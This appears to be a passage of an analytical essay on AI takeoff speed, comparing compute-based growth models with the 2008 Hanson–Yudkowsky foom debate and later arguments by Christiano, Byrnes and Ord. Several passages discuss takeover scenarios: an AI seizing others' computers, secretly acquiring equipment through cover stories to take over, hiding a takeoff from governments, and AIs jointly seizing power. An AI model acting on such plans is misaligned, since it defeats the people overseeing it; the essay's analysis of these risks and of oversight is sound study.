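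The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency progress, focusing mainly on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and estimated that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are about 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

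Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizon, a measure from the non-profit evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the best models doubled about every 131 days after 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth to software. From the distribution of lengths among METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people.

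The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. It measures how quickly the limit set by human tasks rises as research accumulates. The conversion is the most speculative part of the calculation. METR's tasks may not resemble the work of an AI laboratory, and the longest projects matter most here but are the least well represented in any test.

Tadepalli then drew random values for every input 200,000 times, from ranges that the published evidence allows. The returns to capability and efficiency both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the return to capability did in 37%, only the return to efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen.

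A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, and 85% of the fastest fifth did. Yet estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of more than ten. Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for depended on scale. The part that did not was only about 2.6-fold over 11 years. If future progress on fixed chips resembled that part, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1, and no plausible return on capability could make up for it.

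Tadepalli counts only inference compute, so a shortage of compute for experiments would reduce the 49%. In the model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks but never reaches zero. With full automation, the limit set by human tasks would disappear, leaving only the condition on efficiency.

Laboratories will almost certainly keep adding chips, so models with fixed compute test the strength of one feedback loop and are not forecasts. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models progress in one research sector helping the others and higher output paying for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if task automation advances fast enough.

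### Whether the loop is already strong enough

AI already helps with AI research, and companies report that it speeds up their work. This creates a feedback loop, but the loop alone does not make progress accelerate on fixed chips. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises total research output by ε%, with people still doing much of the work. The growth rate then rises only if r·ε is greater than 1. If r is 1.2, ε must exceed 0.83, so AI would already have to account for most of what limits research. If ε is 0.2, r must exceed 5. If a laboratory's staff work twice as fast with AI, that is a one-time gain, and we cannot infer from it how much faster they will work after the next software improvement.

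*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, studies this kind of feedback using simple models of how AI might speed up AI research. Tadepalli describes the paper as separating capability from efficiency and focusing on measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another, as ε does above, without first deriving that response from individual tasks. This requires fewer assumptions about the structure of research but makes less use of historical data.

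In a note on the paper, METR (2026) asks whether to expect AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, to grow faster still. It also warns that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently. If the term means that AI contributes to its own development, laboratories are already doing it. If it means that progress would accelerate with no more chips or people, the claim depends on r, the strength of the feedback loop, and published estimates of r do not yet settle even the case of full automation.

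### Choosing better experiments

Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them, might let AI get around a shortage of compute. A researcher who tests only the most promising tenth of a list of ideas may learn nearly as much as one who tests them all, while using a tenth of the compute.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives research taste a prominent part in its takeoff forecasts and models it as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. In the research-output law, this amounts to replacing R with T·F, where F is the volume of experiments and T is taste. Suppose that compute limits keep F constant, but T rises in proportion to A^m as software improves. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λm−β), which rises if λm is greater than β. This condition does not depend on the elasticity σ, so AI progress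 would accelerate if taste improved fast enough, even if researchers could not replace a single experiment by thinking harder.

Tadepalli's model treats an AI that chooses research directions better than the best human as only more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. Whitfill and Wu include a related factor, how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large models, but they hold it constant. If AI were better at this than people and kept improving, the compute bottleneck in their model would loosen even in the version where σ is close to zero.

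Taste comes close to what Yudkowsky meant by insight in 2008, since it lets a mind skip most of a search. It is also the quantity we have the least data on. Nobody knows how far taste can exceed that of the best human researchers, or how fast it improves with software progress. It may also be impossible to predict an experiment's outcome from what is known beforehand.

### What fixed compute limits

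"Compute" does different jobs in these models, so "fixed compute" can mean several things.

| Job of compute | What stops growing when it is fixed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of capability | The FLOP available for training the next model | Davidson's 2023 model, where training compute determines which tasks AI can do |
| Supply of AI labour | The chips that run AI researchers, though not the number of researchers, which rises with efficiency | Forethought and Tadepalli |
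| Input to experiments | The FLOP available for testing ideas | Whitfill and Wu, together with the supply of labour |

As AI researchers become more efficient, a laboratory can move some of their chips to experiments, but only until it has none left to move. Suppose it has two units of compute, one for experiments and one for running AI researchers, and better software lets those researchers do a thousand times as much work. At σ = 0.5, research output only doubles, as in the earlier table. If the laboratory then moves half of the researchers' chips to experiments, it has half as many researchers but 50% more experiment compute, and research output rises to about three times its original level. Moving nearly all of them could bring it close to four times that level.

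## What did the compute models make clearer?

In December 2008, in the comments on a post about recursion, Hanson told Yudkowsky that he could not see what distinguished a "tremendous" influence of one kind of growth on another from a "fractional" one, and suggested that Yudkowsky define the difference in "a very simple model". The collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky includes no reply. The compute models define this difference, and they also make it possible to test several other claims from 2008.

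### When feedback counts as strong

Yudkowsky also imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that chips would then double in power about every 17 months instead of every 18. But if the engineers were programs running on Intel's chips, hardware six doublings ahead would speed up their progress 64-fold.

Let ε be the percentage by which research speeds up when the technology improves by 1%. Ten years of doublings every 18 months make computers about 100 times as powerful. Yudkowsky guessed that giving engineers those better computers would cut the doubling time to 17 months, which implies an ε of about 0.012. Engineers who are programs running on the chips they design have an ε of 1. As with AI that does part of the work of AI research, growth accelerates only if r·ε is greater than 1. Davidson's 2023 estimate of r for chips was about 5, so ε must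 be above 0.2. The product r·ε is 0.06 for the engineers with better computers and 5 for the engineers who are programs. Yudkowsky's distinction between the two therefore holds up, and the threshold supplies the definition Hanson wanted.

In June 2008, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson was drawing "the wrong graph" by plotting progress against time instead of against the effort that produced it. The equation behind this test, the research-output law, relates improvements in a technology to the research that goes into it, as Yudkowsky wanted, although it comes from Hanson's field, the economics of growth.

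### Between flatline and foom

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to explode, with only a narrow gap in between. In the fixed-compute models, a value of r below 1 does make progress slow down. But laboratories keep buying chips, which changes the result. Once AI does all the research,

growth rate of efficiency = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

with C for compute and A for software efficiency, as before. Suppose that compute grows at a steady rate g and that r = λ/β is below 1. More chips raise the growth rate of efficiency, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it. If efficiency is growing slowly, the first effect is stronger and growth speeds up. If it is growing quickly, the second is stronger and growth slows down. The two cancel when

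λ·g = (β − λ) × growth of efficiency

which gives

growth of efficiency = g · r/(1 − r)

At r = 0.5, efficiency grows as fast as compute. At 0.8 it grows 4 times as fast, and at 0.9 it grows 9 times as fast. If compute doubles every year, efficiency rises 2-fold, 16-fold or 512-fold a year in the three cases.

The range of steady outcomes is wider still if researchers need compute for experiments as well as for AI labour. Suppose a laboratory always gives the same share of its chips to experiments. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 1 and labour and experiments have equal weights, efficiency growth settles at g·r/(1 − r/2). If σ is below 1, compute for experiments eventually limits progress, and efficiency growth settles at g·r.

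| r | Research needs only AI labour | σ = 1, equal weights | σ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | Explodes | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | Explodes | 6 | 1.5 |

The numbers give the long-run growth rate of efficiency as a multiple of the growth rate of compute. In the last column, no value of r leads to an explosion, which agrees with the condition Whitfill and Wu derived. If σ is only slightly below 1, though, efficiency growth may take a long time to reach its long-run rate.

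If compute grows independently of the AI's own progress, a soft takeoff no longer requires diminishing returns that exactly match the AI's growing ability, because the growth rate corrects itself. For the same reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats fixed compute as a conservative assumption.

Steady growth can still be very fast. Suppose r = 0.8, λ = 0.7, compute doubles every year, and efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. The pace falls from 12 doublings a year to about 7 after one year and about 5 after two, and eventually settles at 4. But efficiency rises about 400-fold in the first year. Hanson and Yudkowsky could each cite this curve as support for their view.

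The model gives less support to the idea that an AI could set off an explosion by seizing other people's computers. Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times the hardware would bring a tenfold speed-up, which corresponds to a λ of 0.25. With Davidson's default of 0.7, the AI would improve about 630 times as fast, so the compute modellers expect more from extra hardware than Yudkowsky did. But if r is below 1, the speed-up fades as the easier ideas run out. The AI ends up far more efficient than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to its earlier level.

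Yudkowsky has two good replies to all this. First, nobody can build a chip factory during a takeoff that lasts a week, so g is effectively zero, and efficiency in the example takes years to approach its steady rate. Second, a constant r rules out the jump in ability he predicted would come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. In the model, r would be below 1 while the AI was weak and well above 1 afterwards. The derivation shows that a wide range of steady outcomes exists if returns change slowly, but it doesn't show that returns will change slowly.

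He also warned that recursion would amplify small irregularities, and the formula supports this. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles efficiency growth, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the multiple from 4 to 19.

### What infinite growth requires

Growth that reaches infinity on a definite date has been part of this subject since Solomonoff's equations of 1985. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally, but he thinks the idealised case shows what drives an explosion. Write the rate of improvement as dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

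t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) is always positive and this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. For f(A) = A², with A starting at 1, the integral is 1. For f(A) = A, which gives ordinary exponential growth, the integral is infinite.

With fixed compute, the research-output law makes f(A) proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Whenever that exponent is above 1, which is the same as r being above 1, the integral is finite. Anyone who works only with this law will therefore conclude that growth faster than exponential always runs to infinity. Ord's counterexample is

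dA/dt = A · log A

with the solution A = A₀^(e^t). Starting from 10, A is about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. It overtakes every exponential, but the integral is infinite, so there is no date at which A becomes infinite. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each of them becomes slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grows, in proportion to its logarithm. It is the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred. Ord considers it a narrow case, since duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it.

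The case stops being narrow when each round of improvement takes time. A differential equation assumes that every gain feeds back at once, but an AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If it never falls below a month, there are at most 12 rounds in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains are. Even f(A) = A² then produces only double-exponential growth.

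A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink toward zero fast enough that their total is finite. Rounds of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink toward zero, but too slowly. A million of them take about 14 units of time, and the total grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, the size of the gains hardly matters, and adding the same amount in every round is enough as long as A has no ceiling.

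Doubling times alone don't show how much each AI system must improve on its predecessor. If software efficiency doubles every five days but a successor still takes 30 days to train, each successor must be 64 times as efficient as the system before it. If the doubling time then halves and the training time stays the same, the next successor must be about 4,000 times as efficient. Counting the training rounds therefore makes a smooth curve of ever shorter doublings look less plausible.

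Ord thinks generation times will reach a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the lithography that prints today's most advanced chips takes decades. The quick improvements cover only a small part of what makes an AI better and would soon be exhausted. He suggests that growth would accelerate while AI shortens each generation, continue as a much faster exponential once generations can't get shorter, and finally level off.

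That middle phase resembles Hanson's forecast that an economy of emulations would settle into a new, faster growth rate, although Hanson's reason was that people make the easy improvements first. Ord's result counts against Yudkowsky's old calculation, which added up ever shorter chip generations, and against the 2008 version, in which a civilisation runs on the chips it designs. Yudkowsky himself had called both unrealistic, and the argument for foom never required growth to become infinite. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

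Foom does depend on short rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky counted time in processor steps. For a chip running at two billion cycles a second, a week is about 10¹⁵ steps and a century is about 10¹⁹. He thought that everything people call fast or slow falls within this narrow range, so a foom could easily be over in less than a week. The argument is good if a round consists of rewriting code, but much weaker if each round includes a training run that already keeps every available chip busy for months.

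### The 2008 positions as settings

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky used these parameters in 2008. Every entry in the two middle columns is an interpretation of what he wrote.

| Setting | Yudkowsky (interpretation) | Hanson (interpretation) | Can it be measured now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to software, r | Below 1 for a weak AI, far above 1 once it understands its own design | Below 1 after the first easy gains | Only from research done mostly by people |
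| Ease of replacing experiments with thought, σ | Above 1 | Below 1 | Barely |
| Growth of compute | A sudden jump, after which it matters little | Steady, then faster as emulations design chips | Yes |
| Time per round | Very short, and shrinking | Months or more | By the laboratories themselves |

The entries for σ are the most speculative. Yudkowsky suggested that people use existing experimental data inefficiently, so a better mind could learn more from it without new experiments. Hanson's thousands of small insights come from building and using tools and are hard to reach by thought alone.

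Compute is the parameter that outsiders can measure best and the one Yudkowsky's case depends on least. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, and the two main estimates of σ contradict each other even though both use the same companies' spending. Laboratories know their own generation times but don't have to report them, so Ord proposes requiring disclosure, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

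### Has the disagreement only moved?

The compute models made the returns to software research, r, a precise parameter, but that is little help while nobody knows its value. *GATE* sets r to 1.25 by default and allows about a tenfold uncertainty in the exponent that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If that range is centred on the default, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4. At 0.4, software efficiency grows two-thirds as fast as compute, while at 4, software progress becomes explosive even on fixed chips, unless a shortage of experiments prevents it. In 2008 people could disagree about which of these to expect, and they still can while citing the same model.

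The models do not seem to have changed many minds either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites surveys by Grace and colleagues in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Researchers' answers to such questions have stayed fairly stable over time.

More data will be of limited help. Ord points out that whether growth reaches infinity depends on f(A) over its entire range, so returns measured over a limited stretch can't confirm it or rule it out. If monthly growth in some measure of AI ability, A, rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%, and the pattern continues, A grows only as e^(0.05t²), which is always finite, though many readers of the economic models would take those figures for the start of a run to infinity. Measurements of AI ability are also rough, and near a borderline, small differences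 in the true values lead to very different futures.

In a post of 3 December 2008, Hanson argued that people should test new abstractions on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. The research-output law meets this standard, since economists had fitted it to many industries before anyone used it for AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking which abstractions, tested before humans existed, would have let an observer foresee humans. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence. Estimates of r have the same problem, because data from human research are weak evidence about a mind that understands its own design. Someone with Yudkowsky's view can therefore accept every published estimate without changing their mind.

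Still, the compute models made the disagreement partly testable, whereas no experiment could have decided whether minds are more like cities or like cars. A laboratory could now hold its researchers' compute constant for a few months, or give one team a tenth of another's, and learn something about σ. It could also record how much research speeds up after each improvement in software, which bears on ε. These tests could show that the loop is far too weak to accelerate at present, or that it is getting close, but they would not settle what happens beyond the human level.

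### Basements and data centres

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether anyone would notice a takeoff. Yudkowsky thought a two-year takeoff would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

They had a similar exchange about factories. Hanson argued that the more an AI depended on distant manufacturers, the harder it would be for it to secretly build the equipment it needed to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought a clever AI could invent cover stories, and might need little more than some proteins ordered by post from a lab. Shulman, discussing emulations, observed that secrets last when the people involved support the project's aims. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from the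 Nazis better than from the Soviet Union, because many of its scientists sympathised with communism.

If a mind fits on a desktop computer, as Yudkowsky suspected, governments have almost nothing to inspect. But if takeoff needs a large data centre, the electricity company, the builders and the chip supplier all know that it exists, and a government can require a licence for it. A hundred thousand H100 chips, for example, draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, at up to 700 watts each.

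How much a government could achieve this way depends on the settings in the table. If r is below 1, limiting chips has a large effect under the steady-growth formula. At r = 0.8, with compute doubling every year, efficiency rises 16-fold a year. If regulators slow compute to a doubling every two years, efficiency growth eventually falls to 4-fold a year, even with no restrictions on research. If r is above 1 and AI can replace most experiments with thought, the explosion can happen on chips that are already installed. Inspectors would see no change in the building or its electricity use, so they would need to know what was happening inside, for example how quickly one model was producing the next. Ord's list of possible rules includes limits on monthly gains in capability and enforced pauses at set levels, and both require that kind of information.

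Better software also makes it easier to train an advanced AI system in a basement. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ in ten years. One chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at a third of that speed could do it in two months. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest known efficiency gains depend on scale, so a method that saves a lot of compute in a data centre may save much less on a single chip.

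## Which questions from 2008 did the compute models leave out?

Anyone can put their own numbers into Davidson's takeoff model and get a date for full automation and a length for takeoff. But the model has no setting for the number of rival projects, the AI systems' goals, or a discovery that makes the compute curve irrelevant. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about all three in 2008. Modellers can reasonably reply that a model can leave out what nobody knows how to measure, but this defence works much better for some of these questions than for others.

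### One project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky's main dispute was over whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest. In a post of 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an AI's improvements would mostly stay inside the project that made them. He thought AIs of different designs would struggle to trade knowledge or improvements to their code. A program can change its own source code far more easily than it can sell the change to a program written differently. He accepted that a general insight, such as a better algorithm for a task many minds perform, might be worth selling. But the buyer would have to understand AI theory to install it, and he expected the first AI that understood AI theory to take off before there were many others.

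Yudkowsky also thought that people would lose out even if AIs shared everything, because nobody could install an AI's improvements in a human brain. He compared humanity in such an economy to a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. The theory of comparative advantage implies that such a country would still have something worth selling, but Yudkowsky replied that explaining a job and checking the result can cost more than the work is worth. Whether AI developers share their gains is therefore a separate question from whether anyone else benefits.

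Davidson's model adds up the world's research spending and gives software efficiency a single value, which assumes perfect sharing, as if every project used the best methods at once. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* allows the AI that can do all cognitive work to be one system or many working together. The studies of fixed compute follow a single developer with no rivals, so they include no sharing between projects. In both approaches, the amount of sharing is an assumption and not a result of the equations.

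Rivals would not be hard to add to the compute models. Suppose the leading laboratory is three months ahead of a rival on the same path. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. If it doubles every week, three months is 13 doublings, and the leader's software is about 8,000 times as efficient. But if the rival can copy every improvement within two weeks, the leader is only two doublings ahead, a factor of four. So a takeoff that is fast for everyone becomes local, with one laboratory far ahead, only if improvements are slow to leak.

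A rival that gets leaked software still has only its own chips. With λ at 0.7, a rival that knows everything the leader knows but has a tenth of the chips improves at about a fifth of the leader's pace.

The modellers' defence is weak here, because outsiders can estimate a laboratory's lead from release dates and can roughly gauge how well followers copy by how quickly they catch up. These estimates would be rough, but no rougher than many of the inputs takeoff models already use.

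### Does money make progress smooth?

In the compute models, software efficiency rises smoothly as research accumulates, which leaves out the possibility that one idea changes everything. In September 2021, Yudkowsky criticized the expectation of smooth progress in a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay arguing for a slow takeoff. A transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky records the discussion, which continued over the following days.

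Christiano's argument depends on investment. If enough people are looking for profitable inventions, somebody will build a slightly worse version of any valuable one first. Yudkowsky replied with an example from the stock market. Shares affected by the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, were falling sharply that week, although he had been reading about the company for several weeks. Far more people can trade shares than can build chips or AI systems, so if foresight did not smooth out prices there, he saw no reason to count on it in AI. Christiano noted that the market as a whole had fallen only 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday, and Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande. The comparison is weak either way, because prices can drop as soon as traders change their minds, but a better AI takes time to build.

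The argument about Go was more useful because it used numbers. Go programs had improved steadily for decades, by about 200 rating points a year by Christiano's estimate. He first judged that DeepMind's programs had arrived about five years ahead of that trend, but then recalculated. By DeepMind's ratings, its strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of normal progress in about five years. Faster hardware accounted for at least two of those years, and he thought ratings from games a program plays against itself exaggerate such gaps. His final estimate was ten years ahead of trend, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

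Christiano explained the jump in Go by how little anyone had invested in Go programs before DeepMind. Companies were already spending heavily on AI in general, so he didn't expect a similar jump in AI as a whole. The remaining disagreement is whether some decisive part of AI is as neglected as Go once was.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both accepted "innovation" versus "industry" as a description of their disagreement. Yudkowsky pointed to the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane flew when earlier machines could not. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation had grown into an industry by then. He accepted the atomic bomb as the closest real case to what Yudkowsky expected, but the Manhattan Project still took years and tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more to make the bomb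 a significantly cheaper way to destroy things than ordinary weapons. Yudkowsky answered that a partly finished invention may have almost no effect. He argued that someone with 95% of the technology for a self-replicating artificial bacterium does not get even 10% of the impact.

They also returned to the comparison with chimpanzees. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, puts human evolution and AI development on a common scale. About 7 million years separate humans from chimpanzees, out of the 500 million since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year. Christiano objected that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could suddenly make their descendants good at both. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but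 forgot to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies, however, want useful systems from the start, so they will probably make the easy improvements early.

Yudkowsky agreed that generality should grow differently when developers aim for it, but he saw no guarantee that a system with most of a human's generality would have much of a human's impact. Alexander concluded that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight, but even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

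A modeller can't estimate from data how likely someone is to have an idea nobody has had yet. After running his simulations, Davidson used his judgement to allow for jumps caused by such ideas, which is fair as long as people quote his final estimates and not the simulation results alone.

### Byrnes's method that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safe, defends the neglected idea. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a small group that discovers a new kind of AI and reaches superintelligence with little warning. Byrnes expects that language models will never be able to, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He states this belief in the post without arguing for it.

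Byrnes's case for a better method starts with the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he thinks runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. Humans went from the savannah to farming, computers and rockets with hardly any change in the design of their brains. He concludes that a powerful learning algorithm exists that nobody yet understands, and that it must be simple enough for human genes to specify. Existing relations between compute and performance would not predict how well it performs. Byrnes notes that these relations differ even between LSTMs and transformers.

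Byrnes guesses that the new method will need a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would take about 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips running at full speed could do that in a little over three weeks, and tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford it. Once the method does anything impressive, he thinks at most about 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence, compared with millions in the forecast *AI 2027*.

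Byrnes expects such a short distance because of how the two kinds of system learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful early but have a natural limit. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, did with board games. By the time it could do something that language models cannot, it would have solved the hard problems and would soon pass the human level. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, his doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because he thinks an AI that can do brilliant AI research would already be brilliant at everything else.

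Byrnes also expects takeoff to be local, which brings back the other question the compute models left out. Christiano had suggested that many trustworthy AI systems could use up the opportunities a dangerous one would need to grow, such as idle chips and badly defended computers. Byrnes replies that a much more capable system would find opportunities the others had missed. He thinks a few intermediate stages would not help, because at least one step would still be big enough to give its owner overwhelming power.

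Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that early versions of the new method would be worse. They might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain to match top experts, and developers with huge data centres would use them long before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers could also combine the method with language models. He added that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers took many years to develop it. Another reader pointed out that evolution works by small steps, so each component of the brain's algorithm was probably useful before the rest existed. Someone else answered that people who copy a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that works until they add the last part, even though its inventors started from simpler engines.

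Greenblatt's reply seems stronger, because a method can be useful before it is efficient. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that existed before AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this comparison, language models would automate much human work before the new method appeared, so the breakthrough would come in a world that AI had already changed a great deal.

MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that some innovations help more at larger scale. Those innovations were all for existing kinds of network, so we can't infer from them how much compute Byrnes's method would need. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says this dependence on scale is only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress, and that it could support arguments for or against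 a software intelligence explosion.

### Better minds or more of them

In December 2008 Yudkowsky read a 1998 paper in which Hanson modelled an economy with machine workers. He complained that the model made emulated labour cheaper over time but left out minds that think faster than people. Hanson answered that economists normally start with one total quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with how long they work, how fast they think and how well trained they are.

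Yudkowsky replied that having a hundred times as many researchers achieves less than giving the original researchers a hundred times as long, because each generation of ideas builds on the best of the last. Whoever owns computers a hundred times as fast can run more researchers, faster ones, or whatever mixture works best, so the effect must be at least as strong as speeding up everyone's thinking a hundredfold. Davidson used the same argument in 2023 to defend his estimates against evidence that researchers duplicate one another's work. The compute models therefore include Yudkowsky's point about speed.

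The compute models capture much less of what Yudkowsky said about quality. The AI he described rewrites the way it thinks, and each new version can have ideas that the previous one could not. In an equation where efficiency determines how many AI researchers a chip can run, such a rewrite counts only as adding more of the old researchers. Tadepalli's separation of capability from efficiency helps, but only until AI can do every task on Davidson's list, which consists of tasks that people were paid to do in 2020. An AI that can also do something no human has ever done still scores no more than 100% on that list.

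Developers already have a milder version of this problem. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that some algorithmic improvements can't be counted as efficiency gains. These include training a model on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

A reader of the post objected that these can be counted, because a small model trained in these ways performs as well as a larger model without them. The reader also credited such training with advanced mathematics and programming that had been "far out of reach" for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both claims can be true. Suppose the old method's score on a test rises from 40% to 60% as compute grows and then levels off. If a new method takes a small model from 40% to 55%, a modeller can look up how much compute the old method needs to reach 55% and calculate a multiplier.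 If the new method reaches 70%, the modeller can't calculate a multiplier, because the old method can't reach that score with any amount of compute.

The modellers' defence holds for minds beyond the human level, because nobody can test one. But if later systems keep reaching levels that the old methods never could, an equation that counts only copies will understate what those systems can do.

### Emulations and typed-in knowledge

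Modellers had good reason to drop brain emulations from their forecasts, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. They kept the theory's most useful idea, that a laboratory can copy a skilled worker for the cost of running the copy. Shulman's 2008 equation applies equally well whether the worker is a scanned engineer or a trained network.

A brain emulation would have the motives and habits of the person it copied, which made it easier for Hanson and Shulman to argue about loyalty, leaks and revolt. An artificial system's motives depend on its training. Emulations would also be hard to improve. Yudkowsky called the brain undocumented "spaghetti code" and asked who would trust a "giant messy undocumented neural network" when better minds were available. Developers now use artificial networks that fit this description nearly as well.

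The compute models were also right to drop Lenat's method of typing in knowledge by hand, but content still matters, and the models include it as data, under software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as using less training compute to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data, and therefore calls "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) goes further and proposes that forecasters use three terms (compute, algorithms and data) instead of two. The essay attributes a large share of what people call algorithmic progress to data, but acknowledges that it relies on experience and lacks detailed evidence.

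If the claim is right, it matters for takeoff because an idea for a better network can be reused freely, while a collection of expert answers covers only the subjects those experts know. Ten thousand extra AI researchers might write better code immediately but still have to wait for data about factories or laboratories. Data can also be bought and sold, as Hanson expected content to be.

The old argument over Cyc has also returned in a new form. In the discussion under his 2025 post, Byrnes considered how an AI would learn to run a restaurant. He thinks people who work with language models imagine collecting emails and files from many successful restaurants, or building a simulated one for training, whereas a person would simply take over a restaurant and learn. If developers must prepare material for every job, takeoff will be more gradual and Hanson's emphasis on content will look right.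 Modellers can't easily excuse leaving this question out, because laboratories know what they spend on data and could report it separately from spending on algorithms research.

### What the AI wants

Yudkowsky was interested in takeoff because he was concerned with what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence that wants to help people. If one system pulls ahead of everyone, its aims decide what happens next. He thought an AI with randomly chosen aims would turn the galaxy into something people would find worthless. A clumsy attempt to make an AI kind, such as rewarding it for pictures of smiling people, might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. When modellers stopped asking whether takeoff would be local, they also lost the reason one system's aims had mattered so much.

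The AI's aims also affected the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky's nightmare was a mind built without much understanding, which improves itself by trial and error until it is clever enough to redesign itself. He contrasted it with a mind that changes itself only when it can prove the change safe. This second mind would understand itself better, which would speed up its self-improvement, but it would have to delay some improvements until it had verified that its goals would survive them.

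The compute models assume that AI systems doing research carry out the work they are given. Davidson discusses disloyal AI only outside the equations. If people align AI with their wishes, he expects its use to lag behind its abilities, taking about ten years to grow from 20% to over 95% of tasks, because of laws, caution and resistance from workers. If they fail, he expects its impact to grow faster than its abilities, and to jump when the systems first realise together that they can take power from humanity. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will be able to take power while it still adds less than $3 trillion a year to the economy.

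Christiano defended treating the two subjects separately, and in the 2021 exchange he called the danger from misaligned AI "nearly totally orthogonal" to the speed of takeoff. He thought that people who build powerful systems with goals different from their own are creating rivals, and that they would do this by default unless they deliberately tried to avoid it. In his view, a fast takeoff only makes advance preparation more useful. Yudkowsky, by contrast, traced much of the threat to AI becoming too strong, too quickly, for anyone to correct it.

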